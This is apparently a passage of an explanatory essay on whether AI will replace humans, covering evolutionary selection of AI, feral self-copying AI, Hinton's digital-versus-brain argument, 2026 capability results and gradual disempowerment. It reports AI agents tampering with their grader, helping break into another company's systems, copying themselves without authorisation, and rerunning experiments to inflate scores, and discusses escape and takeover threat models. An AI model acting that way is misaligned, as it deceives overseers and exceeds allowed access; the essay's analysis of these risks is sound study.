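After 100 generations the slower variant is still common, but after 1,000 it makes up only about one copy in 21,000. The last column shows that a rare variant can look harmless for a long time and then take over suddenly.

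How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year. By that definition, 1,000 generations would take 250 to 1,000 years, though AIs that modified themselves could take much less time.

The faster variant also has to keep its advantage. If customers preferred it for 500 generations and then preferred the slower one by the same margin for the next 500, the two would end up equal again. Imperfect inheritance can also cancel the advantage. If 1 percent of the faster variant's copies lose the trait in each generation, it grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 relative to the slower one, so it no longer gains. The same happens if people find and delete 1 percent of its copies in every generation. Human control of a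 harmful trait can therefore miss most copies in each generation and still work, as long as it removes copies faster than the trait's advantage adds them.

### People as breeders

The best-known reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development may well meet Lewontin's three conditions, which can hold even when people do the selecting, as they do for dogs. But they argue that these conditions are only a minimum, and that two further features explain why evolution in the wild produces so much selfishness. Wild animals control their own reproduction, and selection among them is blind, since nobody chooses which traits should spread.

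They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI, but he supports the claim that it produces selfishness with examples such as lions, where no breeder is involved. Many dog breeds were selected just as strictly but became meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating.

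Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, whereas current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also usually try to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, takes the same side, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, to the point of slavishly pleasing its users. Hendrycks also predicted flattery, but as a way for AI to merely seem useful, so the flattery we see in chatbots is weak evidence for either view.

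Boudry and Friederich think that whether a domesticated AI is safe depends on what its breeders want. Some dog breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI.

They also doubt that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care a great deal about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards. But these examples depend heavily on who suffers when something goes wrong. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while a company that buys a ruthless trading program may profit greatly as other people bear the losses.

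*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, provides some experimental support for this distinction. Players turned to unsafe choices when they were behind, but made fewer of them where the private risk was greatest. Liability laws could recreate that condition for AI if courts were able to trace the harm.

Boudry and Friederich reject the objection that a clever AI could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them, because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their answer works against an AI that schemes, but selection can favour misleading behaviour without any scheming. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, while the AIs design those descendants. If fooling the human evaluators adds to an AI's success beyond what its real ability contributes, later generations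 become both more capable and more deceptive. Harris suggests rewarding AIs for performance on well-defined computational tasks, where there is no human judge to fool. That would be hard for work such as giving advice, where human judgement is the only test.

### When the breeder does not get what was ordered

Breeders can also change a trait without meaning to. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of twenty AI agents that differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem and received payment for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a slightly reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents were never told the payment rules and had no memory, so they could not plan.

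In one market, wrong answers cost money, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, agents paid for every token, or piece of text, that they produced. Their output fell by about half, and their accuracy dropped from 37 to 10 percent, even though the payment rule did not depend on accuracy. Agents that wrote less did less working out, so selecting for brevity also selected for wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

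A real customer would soon notice that nine in ten answers were wrong and stop paying, and getting arithmetic wrong is not the same as being selfish. Still, the experiment weakens the idea that domesticated AI will have whatever traits its breeders want. It will have the traits they reward and any others that happen to come with them, some of which may be much harder to notice than a wrong sum.

### The argument over feral AI

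Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous in the way he fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time or money. Such AIs would be like feral animals, which have escaped domestication and breed on their own. The two sides disagree about how likely this is, and their debate became much livelier in 2026.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think breeding offers less protection than it seems to. Farmers select cattle for milk and meat, which doesn't affect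 their control of the herd, but AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control cattle.

Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only play chess. An AI that understands people and computer networks has abilities that directly affect whether anyone can control it, even if it doesn't want to escape.

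His critics had also objected that once anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of people do the selecting. Boudry pointed out that domestication has usually worked this way, as when countless medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan. So many different tastes also make it less likely that all AIs will develop in the same direction. Criminals might breed AIs for harmful purposes, but then the harm would come from what people want rather than from blind evolution, though that difference would matter little to the victims.

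Boudry concedes that it is plausible that self-copying AIs are "bound" to get loose, by accident or through malice, and that nobody would be able to stamp them out completely. He then expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry admits one exception in a footnote: humans drove several large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He sets it aside because feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. But humans are the only species to have had a very large advantage in intelligence over their competitors, so the exception may be the best comparison available.

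*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in Quillette, made the same case to a wider readership in May. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered a shorter version that Boudry had sent to their journal. Their *Reply to Boudry* argued that people can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, so tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These results show that AIs can reproduce on their own but, as the three scientists acknowledge, not that any population is already doing so and evolving.

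Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that dog breeders also went by outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. He added that language models have no goals beyond those people give them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them for anything. An episode that Lo and Zhao recount makes this less reassuring. During a capabilities test at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is not the process Hendrycks describes, because the agents did not come from thousands of generations of blind selection. But being given a task may be enough to lead agents past the limits people set for them, even if they have no instinct for survival.

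The two sides are closer on policy than the exchange suggests. Boudry and his opponents both support banning the release of self-copying AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds, because regulators can act on the difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution only if they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other.

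### Tyler Cowen's demand for a model

When Hendrycks's paper came out, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 percent had offered only verbal arguments, when biology and economics have many formal models. He wanted any model to reflect that people will reproduce the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to make an AI's rewards depend on its work, as they do with employees, and to stop investing in it if it shirks.

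Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT have since built a model that includes something like the first of these. Their AIs can either serve people, which takes a fraction *c* of their resources, or use everything to copy themselves. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits every member of an AI lineage at once. People then help restore some of the AIs, correctly favouring the helpful ones with probability *s*. Helping people therefore works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but more of the lineage survives a disaster.

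If people offer nothing except this rescue, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if that comes out negative, and at most 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, and *h* is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what it loses because people sometimes rescue the wrong AIs, and the third is what it loses because AIs can rescue themselves.

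If the chance of a shock is 2 percent and the cost of helping is 10 percent, selection favours helpful behaviour 20 percent of the time, provided people never make mistakes and AIs can't restore themselves at all. If people judge correctly only 90 percent of the time, that figure falls to about 8 percent, and below roughly 86 percent accuracy it falls to zero. Even with perfect judgement, it reaches zero once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

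Cowen's point that people favour the AIs that please them changes the result a great deal. Lo and Zhao also let people reward AIs in normal times, with a bonus worth a fraction *B* of what an AI normally earns. Selection favours fully helpful AI whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 90 percent accuracy and a 10 percent cost, a bonus of 12.5 percent is enough. Customers who pay somewhat more for AI that serves them well could keep it helpful, as long as they can tell which AI does so and have something to pay with.

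General benefits to humanity don't have this effect. If helpful AIs make people richer, and people spend the money on all AIs alike, the unhelpful ones gain just as much without giving anything up. So Samuel Butler's hope that machines would treat us kindly because they need us is only half right, because people must also reward the kind machines in particular.

### Whether people can keep selecting for millennia

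People have bred dogs for well over ten thousand years, so domestication can last longer than any government has. Many dogs have gone feral without threatening human power. One commenter on Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because of the traits that earlier breeders chose. AIs that escape human control might likewise keep some of the friendly behavior people selected for. But dog breeders could safely make mistakes because they were far more intelligent than dogs, and people may not have that advantage over AI for long.

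Lo and Zhao find several ways selection by people could weaken. AIs might become better at restoring themselves, or so numerous that people's help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which AIs deserve support takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. If people keep AIs helpful through strict control alone, the helpfulness erodes once the control ends. Very heavy penalties can make things worse if the tests are imperfect, because AIs then benefit from looking obedient or evading control.

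This last result bears on the dispute over whether control has to be perfect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that imperfect control will select most strongly for ways to escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and they want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In the example of the 1 percent advantage, deleting 1 percent of the faster copies was enough, but only because every copy was equally easy to find. If some copies are harder to find and pass that trait on, they keep most of the advantage and gradually replace the others. Imperfect control can therefore last only while the people running it improve their tests as fast as AIs get better at passing them, and they would have to keep this up for thousands of years without a long lapse.

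Tomasik's essay describes another way the contest could end. He does not expect competition to last forever, because it is unstable, whereas a singleton, meaning a single controlling authority, is stable. A computer can prevent the kind of rebellion a king might face by reprogramming its servants to want to obey. Once one faction wins, or all the factions reach a stable agreement, selection stops, and whatever values the authority then has could last indefinitely. If people controlled the singleton, it might keep machines domesticated for good. Tomasik expects that people would eventually be too slow to run things and would have to pass control to trusted AIs or to human minds copied into computers.

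Contrary to Hendrycks's fear, Boudry and Friederich also expect natural selection to fade. They suggest that superintelligent AIs would design their own successors rather than rely on a process as clumsy as blind evolution. This may be a good reason not to expect selfish machines, but it doesn't imply that people will stay in charge. Machines that direct their own evolution would already have replaced us in the sense that matters here, even if they were considerate.

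Domestication doesn't rule out replacement either. An obedient machine can do most of the thinking, and people who prefer obedient machines will probably give them more work than they would give unruly ones. If human institutions then come to run without needing people, the breeders will have lost their influence even though nobody bred a selfish machine.

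## Brains and digital machines compared: Geoffrey Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all of today's neural networks. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he concludes that digital computers are probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge and that they could soon surpass us in intelligence. His argument starts from hardware and concerns how brains and computers store what they learn and pass it on.

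### Why a model can outlive its machine

A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the others. Digital chips do arithmetic exactly, so the same weights give the same model on any suitable machine. If a fire destroys the data centre, anyone with a backup of the weights can run the model elsewhere. Hinton therefore calls digital models immortal, though this depends on someone keeping a backup.

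The connections in a brain have strengths too, but those strengths only work in that brain. No two people have the same neurons wired in the same way, so copying every connection strength from one brain to another would produce nonsense. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

Teaching partly gets around this. The older brain produces outputs, mostly sentences, and the younger one adjusts until it can produce similar ones. Hinton calls this slow and painful. Writing helps a lot, since Euclid's proofs have survived for more than two thousand years and a single book can teach a million people. But each reader has to learn geometry from the beginning, and whatever Euclid knew but never put into words is lost.

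### How quickly each can share

Copies of a digital model can skip the teaching. Training works by calculating, for every weight, how a small change would affect the model's errors on some examples. The full list of these results is the gradient. Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights *w*, and each reads a different batch of text and calculates its own gradient, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. Every copy then makes the same update:

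new *w* = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the batches are equally large, the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient for all the text together, so each copy changes as if it had read everything. This works because any given weight does the same job in every copy. Brains have no such matching parts.

In a July 2025 interview, dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), while networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their gradients. Conveying one trillion bits in speech would take 10 billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of nonstop talking at one sentence every five seconds. According to the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, digital models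 are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

Counting bits exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Much of a gradient is noise or repetition, while an expert can learn a great deal from a short sentence because they already know the background. A thousand copies also don't learn a thousand times as fast as one, because they get a more accurate gradient but still take only one step with it. But the gap is too large for these corrections to close. Even if 99.9 percent of the trillion bits were worthless, the speaker would still need a year and a half to convey the rest.

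Hinton also thinks machines may be better at learning than brains. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Another explanation is that the brain may be better at learning a lot from a little experience, and the chatbot better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has some 40,000 connections for every second of its life. A chatbot has far fewer connections and has read more than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Chatbots also need a lot of computation to learn what they know. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines,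 the speaker roughly estimated that a human lifetime involves only slightly more computation than the largest training run up to then. So the case that digital machines are better at sharing what they learn is much stronger than the case that they have a better way of learning.

### The price in energy

Exact copying requires digital precision, which takes energy. A digital chip treats every voltage as a 0 or a 1, and multiplying two 16-digit binary numbers the simple way takes about 256 one-digit multiplications, plus the additions. An analogue circuit can multiply by putting a voltage across a conductor, because the current equals the voltage times the conductance. This takes very little energy, but the answer differs slightly between devices. Hinton suggests that engineers could build low-power computers that, like brains, exploit the quirks of their own hardware, but what those computers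 learned would also be lost when the hardware failed.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, and large models need many chips. The gap is smaller if we count the whole body, which the brain needs in order to work and which uses about 100 watts in total. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the H100 costs seven cents an hour to power, far less than most people's wages. Biology's energy efficiency therefore protects human jobs only where a machine would need a very large number of chips to do the same work.

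Machines have a big advantage in speed. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one.

| | Human brain | Digital machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre | Textbook figures |
| Switching speed | Up to a few hundred pulses a second | About a million times faster | Textbook figure; Bostrom |
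| Size | About 1.3 litres, 100 trillion connections | No fixed limit; about 1 trillion connections in the biggest chatbots when Hinton spoke | Textbook figure for volume; Digital Scholarship |
| Power use | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one H100 chip | Textbook figure; Nvidia's specification |
| Lifespan | Rarely more than 100 years | Some years for a chip, no fixed limit for a model | Hinton on models |
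| Copying | By teaching, at about 100 bits a sentence | Exact, with trillions of bits shared at a time | dig.watch |

### Which of the brain's limits are strict

The speed of nerve signals is probably the strictest limit. A nerve signal is a wave of charged atoms crossing a membrane, and it travels much more slowly than light or an electrical signal in a wire. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up room and push the neurons further apart. Even at 120 metres a second, a signal needs more than a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and most of the brain's fibres are slower than that. Light in a glass fibre covers about 250 kilometres in the same time, so a computer that wide could send a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

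The limit on copying is just as strict, for the reason Hinton gives. The other limits seem easier to relax. Caesarean sections have already loosened the limit that the birth canal sets on the size of a baby's head. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. That was a heavy burden for ancestors who often went hungry, but it matters much less to people with plenty of food. Genetic engineering might produce larger or more efficient brains, at least until blood supply and cooling became a problem, and medicine might make brains last longer.

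Bostrom also lists gentler improvements, including better infant nutrition, less pollution, and drugs for memory and concentration. Institutions such as scientific journals can make whole societies cleverer too. He wants people to pursue all of this vigorously, but none of it would remove the strict limits.

Scanning a brain slice by slice and running it as a computer program, which Bostrom calls whole brain emulation, would avoid the limits of biological brains. But the result would be a machine, so if emulated people ran the world, machines would still have replaced biological brains.

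### Could enhanced humans keep up?

The physicist Stephen Hsu made the optimistic case for biology in the Nautilus article *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He wrote it about a decade ago, when neural networks had only recently overtaken people at narrow tasks such as recognising images. He expected humans to advance alongside machines because parents would be able to select embryos for intelligence and scientists would learn to edit their genes. Hsu had a stake in the subject because he advised the genetics company BGI and had helped found its Cognitive Genomics Lab.

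Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each slightly. Hsu estimated that improving all of them at once would raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations, which he equated with an IQ of over 1,000. Coin tosses show how such a large number can arise. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so getting all heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. That would never happen by chance, but someone could arrange it by turning the coins over by hand.

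The weak point in Hsu's estimate is the assumption that the variants' effects keep adding up so far outside the observed range. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another or damage something else in the body. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, since IQ scores compare people with other people. Intelligence could still improve a great deal even if the true figure is a small fraction of Hsu's, but no such improvement would make nerve signals travel at the speed of light or let one brain copy another.

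Hsu also predicted a feedback loop in which smarter people invent better machine learning, which then helps them improve human DNA. But such a loop would help machines sooner, because engineers could use a new learning method within months, while a child whose genes were edited today would not be doing research until about 2050. Hsu thought we would need more geniuses partly because he doubted that people could keep improving AI systematically without understanding it more deeply. AI has since improved enormously, though its inner workings are still largely mysterious.

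The long wait for each generation matters much less over a thousand years, which is time for about forty generations, enough to achieve most of the improvement biology allows. The outcome would then depend on the upper limits of biological and machine intelligence, and machines have the advantage in speed and copying. Hsu expected ordinary people to lose the ability to understand what was going on around them. He thought enhanced humans would drive change for the next hundred years but be "perhaps eventually surpassed". Enhancement is therefore a plausible way to delay replacement, but a much less plausible way to prevent it permanently.

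### What machines could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was 167 years old and widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. Kai Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers, which confirmed that every step was valid. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

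People can't yet read the Riemann proof. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So people now know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. The proof was at least a superhuman feat, but only in mathematics.

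ARC-AGI-3 is a quite different test that puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test setup in September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this required a special setup. With the standard setup, it scored about 30 points lower.

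*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the September model beat human performance on 96 percent of the levels. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed but did not accept this as proof of general intelligence. He expected such models to do best where someone can verify the answer, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

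A test that the research group Epoch AI ran in October supports his view. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their techniques with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best result was 15 percent of the human method's gain. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still failed to match it.

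Other tests of research ability give similar results. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested whether agents could improve working solutions to 45 problems in AI development. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap between the starting score and the best score theoretically possible. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Agents often stopped early or tested the wrong ideas. But these figures don't measure how far the models are behind people, because even a brilliant researcher might not reach the theoretical maximum in the time allowed.

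In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65 percent on Epoch AI's everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research. In an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, AI had failed every task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these fast-improving capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

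A machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be bad at inventing training methods because proofs are easier to check. A proof checker shows definitively whether each step is valid, so a machine can try an enormous number of steps and keep the ones that work. In research, an experiment may take days and the result may be luck. This weakness could be temporary or last for decades. Either way, machines already surpass people at some of the hardest intellectual work, so the claim about ability no longer depends entirely on forecasts.

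### Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He wrote that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by it. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Calculators beat us at arithmetic without being better minds. He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists at each task.

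He is right that animals don't form a ladder, but AI models are easier to compare. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, and models that score higher tend to do better on many kinds of test. This is a partial answer, because the index covers only what the benchmarks test.

Machines could replace people even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. If machines become better than people at each of the skills involved in running a company, it doesn't matter whether those skills can be combined into one score. Kelly compares intelligence with physical strength, and points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average human at everything physical. Yet cranes, tractors and lorries have together taken over most heavy work. Specialised AIs could do the same with office work, even if each of them was bad at some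 tasks.

Kelly's question about limits is harder to answer. He asks why intelligence should keep rising far beyond ours when every other physical quantity seems to be finite, and what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. The size of the birth canal and the food supply constrained the human brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if those constraints had stopped it at the highest intelligence that physics allows. But even if no mind could be better than the best human mind, a machine could be faster. A digital mind of human quality running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and could then copy itself.

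Thinking fast isn't enough for most of science, though, and Kelly mocks the opposite belief as "thinkism". Researchers who want to know how cells age have to wait for cells to age, however intelligent they are. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to think that people would remain in charge, because human scientists have to wait for the same cells.

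### David Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AIs will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve rapidly, because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity fell eighteenfold, because the industry spent vastly more money and labour on them.

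Thorstad says that handing the research to AIs would not remove the problem, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers cannot speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. He also warns against assuming that past growth trends will continue. A 1960 model fitted past world population growth well, but it predicted an infinite population by 2026.

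The evidence from AI research is so far consistent with his view. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. But no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that AI had not achieved full self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without human help, though it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

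Thorstad's objection is mainly about speed. He calculates that if machine intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. That is far too slow for anyone expecting an explosion within months, but it fits easily within the thousand years that Turing and Anderson had in mind. Even growth of 0.7 percent a year would produce a thousandfold increase in that time. On this scale, an error in timing like one of Hinton's can matter very little. He predicted in 2016 that AI would be interpreting most medical images within about five years, and he told dig.watch's interviewer that he had been wrong by about a factor of three.

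Diminishing returns would matter over millennia if they were severe enough to put a ceiling on growth. Suppose machine intelligence gains 2 percent of today's level in the first year, and each later year's gain is 1 percent smaller than the one before. Even if the gains continued forever, they would add up to only 200 percent, so machines would never be more than three times as intelligent as they are now. Thorstad's examples don't show that AI faces such a ceiling, since drug companies still discover drugs and chips kept improving. His argument also concerns machines a thousand times more intelligent than people, while replacement might require only machines that are somewhat better, cheaper and easy to copy.

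A slow transition could still turn out very differently from a fast one. Enhanced humans would have several generations to develop. A war or a plague would be more likely to occur before machines could manage without people, and governments would have more opportunities to ban the research or learn to control what it produces.

Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next twenty years at about 20 percent, though he admits that such numbers are only "gut feelings". He told dig.watch that he wants international research institutes to work out how to make the most powerful AIs benevolent, so that they can restrain the malevolent ones that bad people will build, "because we won't be able to." This plan could save humanity, but it would leave machines in power.

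## Losing influence without a takeover: the gradual disempowerment argument

Hinton's plan would deliberately put machines in power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could also lose power without anyone deciding to give it up and without any machine rebelling, which they call gradual disempowerment. One of the six authors, David Duvenaud, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. Duvenaud (2025), in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, put the argument more simply for newspaper readers. He wrote that people might just become obsolete, and that if AI and robots keep improving, "it's what happens by default".

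*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going, and they have no realistic way to get it back. Shareholders leave nearly every decision to managers without being disempowered, because they can still replace the managers. But people could meet both conditions while keeping every legal right they have today.

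### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working for them. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly willing to take part. AI would remove this second protection, which is easy to overlook because nobody designed it.

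Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they produce bread and houses because workers spend their wages on them. If a machine does the work, the money goes to its owner, and companies produce what the owner wants instead. Employers don't have to be hostile for this to happen. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes Duvenaud's expectation that companies will stop hiring because they are waiting for next year's better AI, while the remaining employees spend more and more of their time accepting an AI's suggestions. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he added that investors would eventually stop funding universities because full automation would bring higher returns than educating people.

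States have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A government that gets its revenue from data centres and its security from robots does not need people for either, so a general strike would not threaten it.

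Oil states provide a rough test of this, since a government funded by oil depends less on its people's taxes. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil more than half a century ago, and it has remained one. It still needs Norwegians to staff the oil rigs and the army, though. So democracy can survive when a government depends less on taxes, but nobody has seen what happens when a state no longer needs its people for anything.

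Culture has depended on people because songs, religions and political ideas spread only if someone repeats them. An idea that killed everyone who believed it would soon die out. This limited how harmful a lasting idea could be, but only weakly, as the fashion for smoking showed. If AIs write most of what people read, keep them company and increasingly exchange ideas with one another, an idea could spread among AIs without being any good for humans, though this part of the argument is the hardest to test.

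A loss of influence in one system can also speed up losses in the others. Workers who lose their jobs can now vote for a government that taxes the companies that replaced them. But those companies can spend their profits on lobbying and persuading the public, while the workers have less money for unions and campaigns. The looser rules that result speed up automation. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this account assumes today's institutions serve people well enough for corrections like the tax to work. If they don't, people have less influence to lose than the account assumes, but are also in a worse position to defend it.

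### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at everything can still be useful by doing whatever they are least bad at, which frees others to do what they do best. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why this didn't help horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre that the tractor would otherwise have ploughed, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

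Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on prices. If tractors are scarce and haulage pays 50 cents a ton-mile, a day of the horse's work is worth $5, which is enough to keep it if food, stabling and care cost $4. But factories can build more tractors, and competition will push down the price of haulage until a tractor's daily earnings only cover the cost of running and replacing it. If that cost is $10, haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile and the horse's day is worth $2. The farmer then gets rid of the horse, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is exactly the same as before.

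Horses had survived earlier inventions very well. After the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened, daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But people and goods had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine, however, could eventually do almost everything horses did. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak. Human workers have survived every invention so far, but the example of horses suggests this is only weak evidence that they would survive one that can do all their jobs.

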